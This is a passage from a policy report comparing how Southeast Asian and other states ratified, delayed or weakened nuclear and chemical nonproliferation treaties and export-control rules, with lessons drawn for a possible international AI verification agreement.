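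American pressure is a weaker explanation. *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) compares Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, which were all deciding whether to accept the Additional Protocol while Washington campaigned for universal adoption. Indonesia accepted it and Egypt refused, so the campaign alone cannot explain Indonesia's choice.

### Malaysia's long wait

Malaysia's nuclear regulator began preparing for the Protocol soon after the government signed it. In 2008 it worked with the national manufacturers' federation to send questionnaires to companies that might make equipment the Protocol covers. Experts from the IAEA, the United States and Australia then trained Malaysian officials. In 2011 the regulator expected company visits to end that year and meetings between government agencies to start in 2012, more than six years after signature, according to its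 presentation *Current Status on Safeguards Implementation in Malaysia* (Hassan and Kostor, 2011).

Malaysia also wanted a new law first. In 2016 it reported that it had nearly finished revising its 1984 atomic energy act and that the revision would allow it to ratify the Protocol, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* (2016). The revision took nine more years. In March 2025 the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, told the upper house that the government would speed up the amended act so that Malaysia could join outstanding nuclear agreements, according to The Star's *Eight protocols needed for Malaysia to use nuclear energy* (2025).

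The lower house passed the amendments that August. The Sun's *Malaysia updates atomic energy law after 41 years for nuclear readiness* (2025) reported that Malaysia still had two instruments to ratify. These were probably the Protocol and a convention on nuclear terrorism, which the 2016 report had listed together for ratification. Bernama's *Act A1779 Gazetted, Atomic Energy Regulatory Scope Expanded* (2025) reported that the law took partial effect on 1 December 2025. In early 2026, the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) still listed only Malaysia's basic safeguards agreement. In May, Malaysia (2026) told the NPT review conference that members should have access to nuclear technology "without discrimination", but did not mention the Protocol. The committee it addressed dealt with peaceful uses, so the omission may mean little.

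The missing law was an obstacle, but Malaysia can legislate quickly when it wants to. According to Hassan and Kostor's slides, the cabinet approved a law on strategic exports on 26 March 2010, parliament passed it ten days later, and the government published it on 10 June, eleven weeks after cabinet approval. Ministers had a reason to hurry, because a Malaysian company had been found to have made parts for the A.Q. Khan smuggling network. Malaysia also signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 and ratified it in 2020, neither of which required it to accept the Additional Protocol.

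Malaysia's delay therefore seems to reflect low priority as much as a lack of capacity. A law allowing foreign inspectors into data centres would also need a register of companies, trained officials and agreement between ministries, and could be delayed just as long.

### Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste

Thailand's record fits the legal explanation better. A new nuclear energy act came into force in February 2017, replacing one from 1961, and the Protocol followed in November. Military coups in 2006 and 2014 probably also slowed the process.

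The Philippines is harder to explain that way, because it created an independent nuclear regulator only in 2025, fifteen years after its Protocol took effect. The timing suggests another motive. The Protocol took effect about two months before a Filipino diplomat, Libran Cabactulan, presided over the 2010 NPT review conference. It would have been awkward for him to urge other governments to adopt an agreement that his own had left pending since 1997. There is no direct evidence that this was the deciding factor, but a deadline of that kind can prompt a government to act on an agreement it has delayed for years.

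Timor-Leste is the clearest case of a state delayed by a lack of capacity. It joined the NPT in 2003, a year after independence, and should have had basic safeguards in force within 18 months, but they took effect only in September 2024, together with the Additional Protocol. With no nuclear industry, it had little reason to assign its few lawyers and officials to this task. The burden on such a state is mainly the work its own government must do, since the IAEA normally pays for its own inspections.

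### Egypt's and Brazil's refusals

Egypt objects to the Additional Protocol because Israel remains outside the NPT, and adds that the Protocol is voluntary. Israel has allowed the IAEA to inspect one small research reactor but not the reactor at Dimona, where most analysts think it made plutonium for weapons. In Egypt's view, stricter inspections for NPT members would widen the gap between its own obligations and Israel's.

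The argument is consistent, but it also helps Egypt avoid questions about its own record. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments, and inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium at its Inshas research centre. Egypt cooperated, and the IAEA did not accuse it of seeking a weapon. Wider access for inspectors would help resolve such doubts, and Egypt's refusal to grant it has not brought Israel any closer to joining the NPT.

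Brazil justifies holding out mainly on disarmament grounds. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any addition to the NPT that tightened restrictions on Brazil until the nuclear powers had made progress in disarming. Brazilian officials add that the constitution already limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and that the joint inspectorate Brazil runs with Argentina provides enough assurance.

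Brazil also has technology that it doesn't want outsiders to see. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them, saying it was protecting its own design. The two sides compromised later that year. Brazil's navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which makes the government wary of inspectors with broad rights of entry. The Protocol allows states to shield commercial secrets, which partly addresses this concern, but a government that fears losing its designs still has to trust inspectors to keep them secret. The same worry would probably arise over chips and model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model.

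Both countries have the means to comply, since they operate nuclear facilities, have experienced regulators and already work with inspectors. Argentina and Saudi Arabia also have not signed, although Saudi Arabia's decision to give up its small quantities protocol shows that it can accept somewhat stricter safeguards when it wants nuclear power.

### The Brazilian–Argentine inspectorate

Brazil and Argentina both ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. After civilian governments returned, their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive sites, and in 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Since 1994, an agreement between the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA has also given the IAEA its own right to inspect.

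ABACC had carried out more than 3,600 inspections by 2025, over 350 of them unannounced, according to figures cited by Hiroshima Prefecture. Its main strength is that each country is inspected by the neighbour with most to fear from its cheating. Because the inspections are reciprocal, they are also easier to defend at home than inspections by IAEA officials.

ABACC replaces only part of what the Protocol does. It is good at checking declared material, while the Protocol's main purpose is to find undeclared activities. The IAEA has not drawn its broader conclusion for Brazil or Argentina. The arrangement has counted for more politically, since the main nuclear exporters agreed in 2011 that membership of a regional inspectorate could, for the time being, stand in for the Protocol when a country wants to buy sensitive technology.

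Southeast Asia has no comparable inspectorate. ASEAN's network of nuclear regulators cooperates on training and security but does not inspect its members. A regional inspectorate for data centres would therefore have to start almost from nothing, and countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have no history of rival weapons programmes to make them want one.

### Unwilling or unable

A public objection is the best sign that a state is unwilling. Egypt and Brazil have objected publicly and never signed. The ASEAN signatories mostly attribute their delay in ratifying to laws, staff and procedures, and they accepted years of foreign training. They would have had little reason to accept it if they had already decided against ratifying, although training also lets a government appear to be making progress.

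Concerns about sovereignty explain some of the hesitation on both sides. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's members agreed in 2021 that concluding a Protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State", but that it is legally binding once in force. Supporters regard the Protocol as the strongest available signal that a state's nuclear intentions are peaceful, and Malaysia has had some of the credit for this for two decades just by signing it.

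The same resolution encourages states to apply the Protocol provisionally, as far as their laws allow, before it enters into force. Whether a signatory does so may indicate how willing it is to accept the Protocol. Malaysia, Laos and Myanmar have not done so. This test is imperfect, because a government without legal power to enter private premises could apply only part of the Protocol.

Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016, under the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal. An AI agreement could use provisional application to give inspectors access to data centres years before parliaments ratified it, but a host state that felt it had been denied the chips or models it was promised could withdraw that access, as Iran did.

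## Why did nearly all of them accept the chemical weapons ban?

Every ASEAN state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which outlaws chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspectors. So have India, which rejected the NPT, and Brazil, which refuses the Additional Protocol. By August 2025 the Convention had 193 parties, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) from its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Israel had signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

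### One rule for every party

The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Unlike the NPT, it has no privileged class of members. Every party gives up chemical weapons, and any party that owns them must destroy them under inspection. The United States and Russia, which held by far the largest stocks, both missed their deadlines, but Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

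The ban covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, even chlorine, which waterworks use every day. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that the Convention sorts chemicals that pose a particular risk into three lists, called schedules, for monitoring. Each schedule has its own rules for trade with states outside the treaty.

| Schedule | What it covers | Trade with non-parties |
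|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents with little or no civilian use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can become mustard gas | Allowed with an end-use certificate until 28 April 2000, then banned |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

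Governments collect figures from their companies and declare them to the OPCW every year. The thresholds for declaration and inspection depend on how dangerous the chemical is. The treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a plant to declare thiodiglycol if it handles more than 1 tonne a year, but inspectors visit only plants that handle more than 10 tonnes. An ink factory using 5 tonnes a year would therefore have to declare it but would not be inspected.

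A plant above the higher threshold can receive at most two routine inspections a year, with at least 48 hours' notice of each. An inspection lasts no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declarations and that it has not diverted anything to weapons. After the first visit, the government and the OPCW normally agree in writing how later inspections of that plant will run. Companies can plan around such inspections much more easily than around open-ended access.

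Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. The state under suspicion has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The Convention protects secrets during a challenge inspection through managed access, which lets the host country remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present, so that a sample does not reveal a company's recipe. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The host can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country,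 although they can watch the exits in the meantime.

In return, Article XI commits members to help one another exchange chemicals, equipment and technical information for peaceful purposes, and not to keep trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the treaty.

### What the trade condition cost outsiders

The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the Convention took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the Convention itself. During those three years, a party could sell these chemicals to an outsider only with a certificate from the buyer's government stating what they were for and promising not to pass them on. The ban covered both sales and purchases, so an outsider with a chemical industry lost suppliers and customers.

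By then 135 states had joined, among them the United States, China, Japan and Germany, so an outsider had few alternative suppliers. But the trade ban was narrow. Most industrial chemicals are not on any of the treaty's schedules, and the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3 remained available with a certificate. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry body, warned before the US Senate's vote in 1997 that American companies could lose about $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out. That was a large sum for those companies but only about 1% of American chemical exports.

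Joining did not remove all the barriers either. The Australia Group, an informal body of exporting countries, had coordinated controls on weapons ingredients since 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its list only partly overlaps with the Convention's schedules, and in principle its controls apply to treaty members and non-members alike. Developing countries complained that this broke the promise in Article XI, according to *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999). Supplier states replied that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they had to keep checking buyers.

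### When Southeast Asia joined

Nine of the ten states that were in ASEAN then or joined later signed the convention in Paris in the first three days it was open for signature, and Laos followed in May 1993. Timor-Leste was not yet independent. The dates come from the OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded (a) | Lag in years |
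|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 13 January 1993 | 11 December 1996 | 3.9 |
| Laos | 13 May 1993 | 25 February 1997 | 3.8 |
| Singapore | 14 January 1993 | 21 May 1997 | 4.3 |
| Brunei | 13 January 1993 | 28 July 1997 | 4.5 |
| Vietnam | 13 January 1993 | 30 September 1998 | 5.7 |
| Indonesia | 13 January 1993 | 12 November 1998 | 5.8 |
| Malaysia | 13 January 1993 | 20 April 2000 | 7.3 |
| Thailand | 14 January 1993 | 10 December 2002 | 9.9 |
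| Timor-Leste | – | 7 May 2003 (a) | – |
| Cambodia | 15 January 1993 | 19 July 2005 | 12.5 |
| Myanmar | 14 January 1993 | 8 July 2015 | 22.5 |

Alignment with a great power explains these ratification dates no better than it explained the nuclear ones. The Philippines and Laos, which lean toward rival great powers, were the first two to ratify, while Thailand, a US ally, took more than twice as long as either.

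Malaysia is the best regional evidence that the trade condition mattered. It has a large petrochemical industry, waited seven years, and then ratified nine days before the trade ban began. Ratification takes 30 days to come into effect, so the ban still applied to Malaysia for three weeks. Thailand also had a substantial chemical industry but missed the deadline by more than two and a half years. It may have been preparing domestic law, as it later did before accepting the Additional Protocol, but a painful embargo should have sped this up.

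The other two late ratifications have more to do with politics and capacity. Cambodia was emerging from decades of war in the 1990s and had few officials to spare for the treaty. Myanmar was under military rule until 2011 and joined in 2015, during the political opening that followed, when its government wanted better relations with the West. In 2014 a local journal had reported that the army was running a secret chemical weapons factory. The government denied it and imprisoned the journalists, so joining also gave it a way to answer the suspicion. The trade ban had applied to Myanmar for fifteen years before it joined.

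### India's stockpile

India signed on 14 January 1993 and ratified on 3 September 1996, more than seven months before the United States or China. After the treaty took effect, it declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard gas, which it had not previously admitted to owning. It finished destroying the stock under OPCW inspection in 2009.

India refused to join the NPT, yet it agreed to give up its chemical weapons and admit foreign inspectors when China and the United States had to accept the same duties. Indian officials still praise the Chemical Weapons Convention as non-discriminatory. But mustard gas was also much easier to give up than a nuclear option, because India had little military use for it against China or Pakistan once it could build nuclear weapons.

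Zanders and French give more weight to the complete ban on chemical weapons that India and Pakistan jointly declared in August 1992. They argue that this reciprocal promise must have played a major role in India's ratification, because neither government then expected to gain an advantage by keeping the weapons. Argentina, Brazil and Chile had made a similar declaration in 1991. However, India presumably already had its mustard gas when it signed the joint declaration, which weakens the South Asian case. Pakistan nevertheless ratified in October 1997, a few months after India's admission. Compulsory declaration and inspection probably reassured it more than the earlier promise could.

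### Egypt's refusal

Egypt again objects because of Israel, but over its nuclear weapons rather than its chemical ones. During the final negotiations Egypt insisted that the Convention address matters vital to its security. Several Arab governments regarded chemical weapons as a deterrent against a nuclear-armed Israel and would not give them up until Israel joined the NPT. Israel signed the Convention in January 1993, but Jordan, which had made peace with Israel, was the only one of the Arab states most directly involved in the conflict to follow.

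The argument explains less well how Arab states had used these weapons. Zanders and French point out that since the Second World War, Arab states had used them against other Arabs, Kurds and Iranians. Egypt itself dropped chemical bombs in Yemen in the 1960s. Not every state in the region accepted the linkage, either. Saudi Arabia ratified in 1996 despite the Arab League's call to stay out, and the other Gulf monarchies did so by the end of 2000. These monarchies relied on outside powers for protection and wanted secure trade for their oil-based economies.

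Zanders and French counted eight non-signatories in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa in May 1998, and all but Egypt have since joined. The hardest cases joined under political or military pressure, not because of trade. Libya joined in 2004 as it gave up its weapons programmes in a deal with the United States and Britain, Iraq joined after the 2003 invasion, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Egypt, a US partner, has never faced that kind of pressure. It has lost access to Schedule 2 chemicals, but its main chemical exports are fertilisers, which the treaty's schedules do not cover.

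### Trade, equality or low military value?

The ratification dates in the OPCW register allow a rough test of the trade condition. If fear of the embargo had driven membership, states would have hurried to join before the deadline of 29 April 2000. Six states, including Malaysia, joined in the last eleven weeks, compared with the three or four expected at the average pace since 1997. No state joined in the next fifteen weeks. The deadline therefore seems to have had only a small effect.

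An earlier deadline, the Convention's entry into force, worked much better. In the four weeks before it, 17 states ratified, including the United States and China on the same day. Founding members could take part in the first conference and stand for the first Executive Council, and their citizens could apply for jobs in the new inspectorate. Before entry into force, 87 states joined, followed by 48 in the three years between then and the Schedule 2 ban, and 58 after the ban. In April 2001, a year into the ban, 31 signatories had still not ratified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Convention Signatories and States-Parties* (2001).

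These dates may understate the effect of trade, because a government that ratified in 1995 could already see the embargo coming. The American case shows how trade pressure could work through industry. Chemical companies had advised negotiators for years, and by the time the Senate voted, they preferred inspections that protected their secrets to being shut out of foreign markets. Their support helped the treaty pass 74 to 26, a few days before it entered into force. American membership then made it more costly for other countries to stay out. But lobbying in Washington cannot explain why Laos or Fiji ratified.

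Zanders and French attribute much of the variation to each state's position in its region's conflicts. Article XI was irrelevant to governments facing an enemy that might destroy them. For states at the edges of such conflicts, such as Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, trade and technology could be decisive. Many African states outside any chemical rivalry had nothing to fear from the weapons and little to gain from the ban, so technical cooperation was a main reason to accept the obligations of joining. This account fits the broad pattern of membership, but Zanders and French infer motives mostly from public statements and geography, and a government seeking aid has reason to emphasise Article XI whether or not it determined the decision.

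Low military value was probably the main reason near-universal membership was possible. Most states had no chemical weapons and no plans for them, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making them. The holdouts were concentrated in the one region where several governments still saw a use for them. But low military value only removed a reason to refuse. Equal treatment removed another, and India's choice suggests that this was important. The trade rules and the founding deadline gave governments a reason to act sooner. After 2003 the OPCW also ran a campaign for universal membership, and 35 more states joined, most of them small, poor or recovering from war.

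An AI agreement could copy the same rule for every member, the deadline and perhaps the trade condition. It could not rely on the technology having little military value, because governments expect frontier AI to bring them both wealth and military power.

### Late laws and doubtful declarations

The Convention requires each party to pass a law that applies the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies at home, with criminal penalties. Without such a law, a government may have no power to demand figures from a factory or prosecute someone who makes a weapon. States have often ratified first and legislated later. Malaysia passed its law in 2005, five years after ratifying, and Indonesia passed one in 2008, ten years after. The Philippines, the first ASEAN state to ratify, adopted a dedicated penal law only in 2025.

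India's parliament acted sooner, passing a law in 2000. According to the law's statement of purposes on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, it required companies to register and created a national authority to collect data, check declarations and coordinate inspections. But the government did not bring it into force until 2005, eight years after the treaty began to bind India. By then India had already admitted inspectors and begun destroying its stock, so the lack of a law in force does not prove that a state is evading its duties.

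Declarations depend on what governments choose or manage to report. Governments must report the previous year's industrial activity by the end of March, and the OPCW regularly publishes notes on who has submitted, such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Late declarations are easier to spot than false ones. In 2019 the United States accused Myanmar of failing to declare a mustard gas programme from the 1980s and the plant that had served it. Myanmar denied having chemical weapons. Routine inspections could not settle the dispute because they go to the sites a government has listed.

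### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspection exists for this kind of dispute, but no party had requested one between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons had also gone unused. Syria provided the clearest occasion, as reports of attacks continued after it joined. Ahmet Üzümcü, who then headed the OPCW, later said in a speech that members should have invoked the mechanism but none was willing (Uzumcu, 2024). He had no authority to invoke it himself, so he created a separate fact-finding mission in 2014.

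Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, a search that finds nothing would appear to clear the accused, and the accused could respond with a request of its own. Challenge inspections also apply less equally than the treaty text suggests, because the American implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

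A challenge inspection could also run into delays at the border. As of May 2025, 20 parties had given the OPCW no usable information on visas for its inspectors, 51 had not named the airports or other points where a team could enter, and 107 had sent nothing on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. All these arrangements are compulsory and cost little, so the gaps suggest that many governments never expected an inspection.

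Some states have asked the OPCW for help themselves. It worked in Malaysia after assassins used VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. It has also carried out missions in Britain, Germany, Iraq and Ukraine. An invited visit suits a hedging government because it does not begin with a rival's accusation and the government keeps some control over it.

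Sudan is an example of a less willing suspect. The United States says that Sudan used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In March, the United States asked Sudan to declare any munitions and production facilities and to work with the OPCW, in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) to the Executive Council. It then tightened its sanctions in July, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). In September, a group of former OPCW officials published a report based on interviews with eight witnesses. They found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals but could not establish that weapons were the cause, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Inspectors with access to the sites could look for munitions and chemical traces, but at the end of November outside experts and governments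 were still calling for an investigation.

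## Which nonproliferation rules did they dilute, and how?

Egypt openly refused treaties and drew suspicion for it. Southeast Asian governments have more often accepted rules in a form that burdens them less than the sponsors intended. They have done this with rules on foreign nuclear weapons in the region, export controls, the interception of shipments and nuclear disarmament, though the weaker version sometimes contained something the original lacked.

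### The Southeast Asian zone

Ten states signed the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone in Bangkok in December 1995, seven months after the NPT became permanent. All had already agreed under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty's value depends on what it adds to that commitment.

The NPT lets a member host another country's nuclear weapons as long as the owner controls them, as several NATO members do. The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (Centre for International Law, 1995) forbids members to let any other state station or test nuclear weapons on their territory. This was a real concession in a region where the United States had stored nuclear weapons at its Philippine bases during the Cold War. The treaty also forbids members to dump radioactive waste at sea anywhere in the zone, and it permits no reservations.

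Southeast Asian states diluted the Bangkok Treaty's rules on transit. Members may not transport nuclear weapons, but Article 7 lets each of them decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft to its ports and airfields. Singapore can therefore receive American warships without asking what they carry, while a stricter neighbour can turn them away. If the treaty had banned transit, Singapore probably would not have signed it, and Thailand and the Philippines, both American allies, might not have either.

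The treaty's verification rules are weaker still. Each member must have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 18 months of joining, but the NPT already required such an agreement. The treaty creates a commission of foreign ministers and an executive committee of officials, but no inspectors. A member with doubts about another can ask it for clarification or ask the committee to send a fact-finding mission. The suspected state has a seat on that committee, although a two-thirds majority can decide if consensus fails.

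ASEAN members had an obvious occasion to use this procedure in 2010, when a defector from Myanmar's army gave an exile broadcaster photographs of equipment that he said belonged to a secret nuclear programme. Myanmar denied it, and outside experts disagreed about the evidence. No ASEAN member is known to have requested a mission, just as no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Myanmar's neighbours could leave the matter to the IAEA. Governments that copied this design for AI would have no equivalent of the IAEA to fall back on.

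### The protocol without signatures

The zone treaty has a protocol for the five nuclear-weapon states to sign, promising to respect the treaty and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or within the zone. Nearly thirty years after the treaty took effect, its members still do not have that promise.

The main obstacle is the area the zone covers, which includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, reaching up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. A promise not to use nuclear weapons "within the zone" could bar an American submarine there from firing at a target far outside it. China worried instead about its claims to much of the South China Sea, where several of these economic zones lie. ASEAN and the nuclear-weapon states seemed to have settled their differences in 2011, and ASEAN planned a signing ceremony for July 2012, but it postponed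 the ceremony after France, Britain and Russia attached reservations.

China has since moved furthest. Its foreign ministry said in July 2025 that it had repeatedly offered to be the first to sign the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty (Zhao (2025), *China backs SE Asia as a nuclear-weapon-free zone*). Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that China would sign without reservation once the documents were ready (The Jakarta Post (2025), *Malaysia says China ready to sign SEA nuclear weapons free treaty*). He had also reported that Russia was ready and that the United States was still reviewing the text (Nor Afandi (2025), *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation*). In September he added that the United States had begun to show interest in signing without conditions, but that China's signing would be a lengthy process (Baharin (2025), *China’s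 SEANWFZ Protocol Signing Preparations On Track*). His accounts of the Russian and American positions deserve some caution, because Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and wanted a success.

In their May 2026 summit statement, the region's leaders still welcomed any nuclear-weapon state willing to sign without reservations and to confirm this in writing beforehand (ASEAN, 2026). They also asked experts to look for ways to bridge the differences with the states that have reservations. The demand for written assurance suggests that the 2012 failure still rankles.

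China would gain a diplomatic advantage over Washington by signing and would give up little, because it already pledges never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states or nuclear-weapon-free zones. ASEAN could have had several signatures with reservations years ago but has preferred to wait for ones without, which suggests that its members care about the wording of great-power promises even when they cannot enforce them.

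### The factory at Shah Alam

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya wanted thousands of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. In 2001 the network contracted Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company with a factory at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, to make 14 kinds of aluminium centrifuge part for about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million).

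B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's close associate, arranged the deal. A Swiss engineer supervised production and, according to the Malaysian police, took back the drawings when the workers had finished. The factory shipped its parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. That October the German owners of the ship *BBC China* diverted it to Italy at the request of Western governments, and officials there found centrifuge parts in crates bearing the company's name. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December.

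The affair embarrassed Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, whose son was a major shareholder in the parent company. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police cleared it. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008. The country had no general law requiring companies to get a licence to export goods that could help make weapons, so prosecutors would have struggled to find an offence even if the managers had known more than they admitted.

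Malaysia took six years to close the gap. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 requires permits to export, tranship or broker listed goods and technology, and allows the death penalty where an illegal export leads to someone's death. The lower house passed it a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to Washington for President Obama's first Nuclear Security Summit. The scandal gave Malaysia a reason to legislate, but it seems to have acted when it did because of the summit. In July 2025, Malaysia also began using the act to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

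### A resolution that bound everyone

The Khan affair also led the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports, transit, transhipment and financing. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding, so governments could not delay these obligations by putting off signature.

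Indonesia objected to the method, arguing in the Council's debate that states take on legal obligations voluntarily and that the Charter gives the Council no authority to legislate for the world. India and Pakistan raised similar complaints. The Council's supporters replied that negotiating a treaty would take years and that a single country without controls could serve as a smuggler's base, as had just happened in Malaysia. Both arguments are sound and would recur if the Council tried to impose AI rules.

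The resolution still leaves the important decisions to governments. It calls for "appropriate effective" laws without defining those terms, and the committee that oversees it can collect reports and arrange assistance but cannot inspect or punish states. Southeast Asian states have used that freedom in very different ways.

| State | Main law or decree on strategic trade | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | 2002 |
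| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act | 2010 |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act | 2015 |
| Thailand | Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act | 2019 |
| Vietnam | Decree on strategic trade control | 2025 |
| Indonesia | No dedicated law by 2025; separate customs, nuclear and chemical rules | – |

Singapore passed its law before the resolution existed, while negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States. Its port depends on the confidence of foreign customs services. The Philippines took three years after passing its act to issue the implementing rules. Vietnam issued its decree while it was bargaining with Washington over tariffs and wanted easier access to advanced American technology.

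Indonesia's case is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Its nuclear regulator licenses nuclear exports, and its 2008 chemical weapons law covers scheduled chemicals. But scattered rules like these tend to miss ordinary industrial goods with a military use, such as the aluminium parts from Shah Alam.

### Intercepting shipments

In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the goods used to make them. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget. A state joins by endorsing a short list of principles. It agrees, as far as national and international law allow, to search suspect ships in its own ports and waters and to consider letting other states board ships that fly its flag.

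Singapore joined in 2004 and hosted an exercise the following year. The Philippines, Brunei and Cambodia also endorsed the principles. Thailand waited until November 2012 and Malaysia until April 2014, both announcing their support during visits by Obama, and Vietnam followed in May 2014. Indonesia, Laos and Myanmar have stayed out, as have China, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa.

In 2006 Indonesia turned down an American request to join the Proliferation Security Initiative on legal grounds. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally puts a ship on the high seas under the sole authority of the state whose flag it flies. Other countries can board it only in a few cases, such as piracy, and carrying missile parts is not among them. The convention also protects the innocent passage of foreign ships through territorial waters. Indonesia has a special interest in upholding the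 convention, which recognises its claim to the waters between its thousands of islands. It also complained that a few like-minded countries had written the initiative's principles outside the UN.

The legal objection is not very strong, because the principles commit a state only to what the law already allows, and most interceptions take place in port or with the flag state's consent. Worry about precedent explains Indonesia's position better. A government that endorsed boarding in principle would find it harder to refuse a particular request, and in 2004 an American admiral's remarks about patrolling the Strait of Malacca had alarmed both Indonesia and Malaysia. Indonesian ministers did not all agree, and the defence minister, Juwono Sudarsono, was open to taking part case by case.

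The late joiners risked little, because endorsing the initiative's principles creates no legal duty. That is presumably why a visit by the American president was enough to bring them in. For the same reason, the list of more than 100 supporters is a poor guide to which countries would stop a ship.

### The prohibition treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons for every member. No nuclear-armed state took part, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. By the end of 2024, seven of the ten states then in ASEAN had ratified it, Brunei and Myanmar had only signed, and Singapore had done neither.

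The treaty requires little of these governments on inspection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that every non-nuclear member needs a basic safeguards agreement. An Additional Protocol is compulsory only for members that already had one in force on 22 January 2021. Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and Cambodia therefore cannot drop theirs while they remain members, but Malaysia and Laos need not bring theirs into force. A nuclear-armed state that disarmed and joined would have to accept checks at least as wide as those under the Additional Protocol, so the treaty reverses the NPT's practice of placing the strictest requirements on states without nuclear weapons.

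Critics regard the freeze as a missed chance to make the Protocol universal. At the end of 2024, 47 non-nuclear states had basic safeguards in force but no Protocol, and the new treaty puts no legal pressure on them to adopt it. The treaty's defenders can point out that it at least bars states from weakening their existing safeguards commitments, which the NPT doesn't do.

Southeast Asian governments have reasons to prefer the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It gives no member a privileged status, it lets them express frustration over the NPT's unkept disarmament promise, and it forbids almost nothing that the regional nuclear-weapon-free zone had not already forbidden them. Joining also annoys the United States, but without much consequence. In October 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, and the Philippines, an American ally, ratified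 it four months later.

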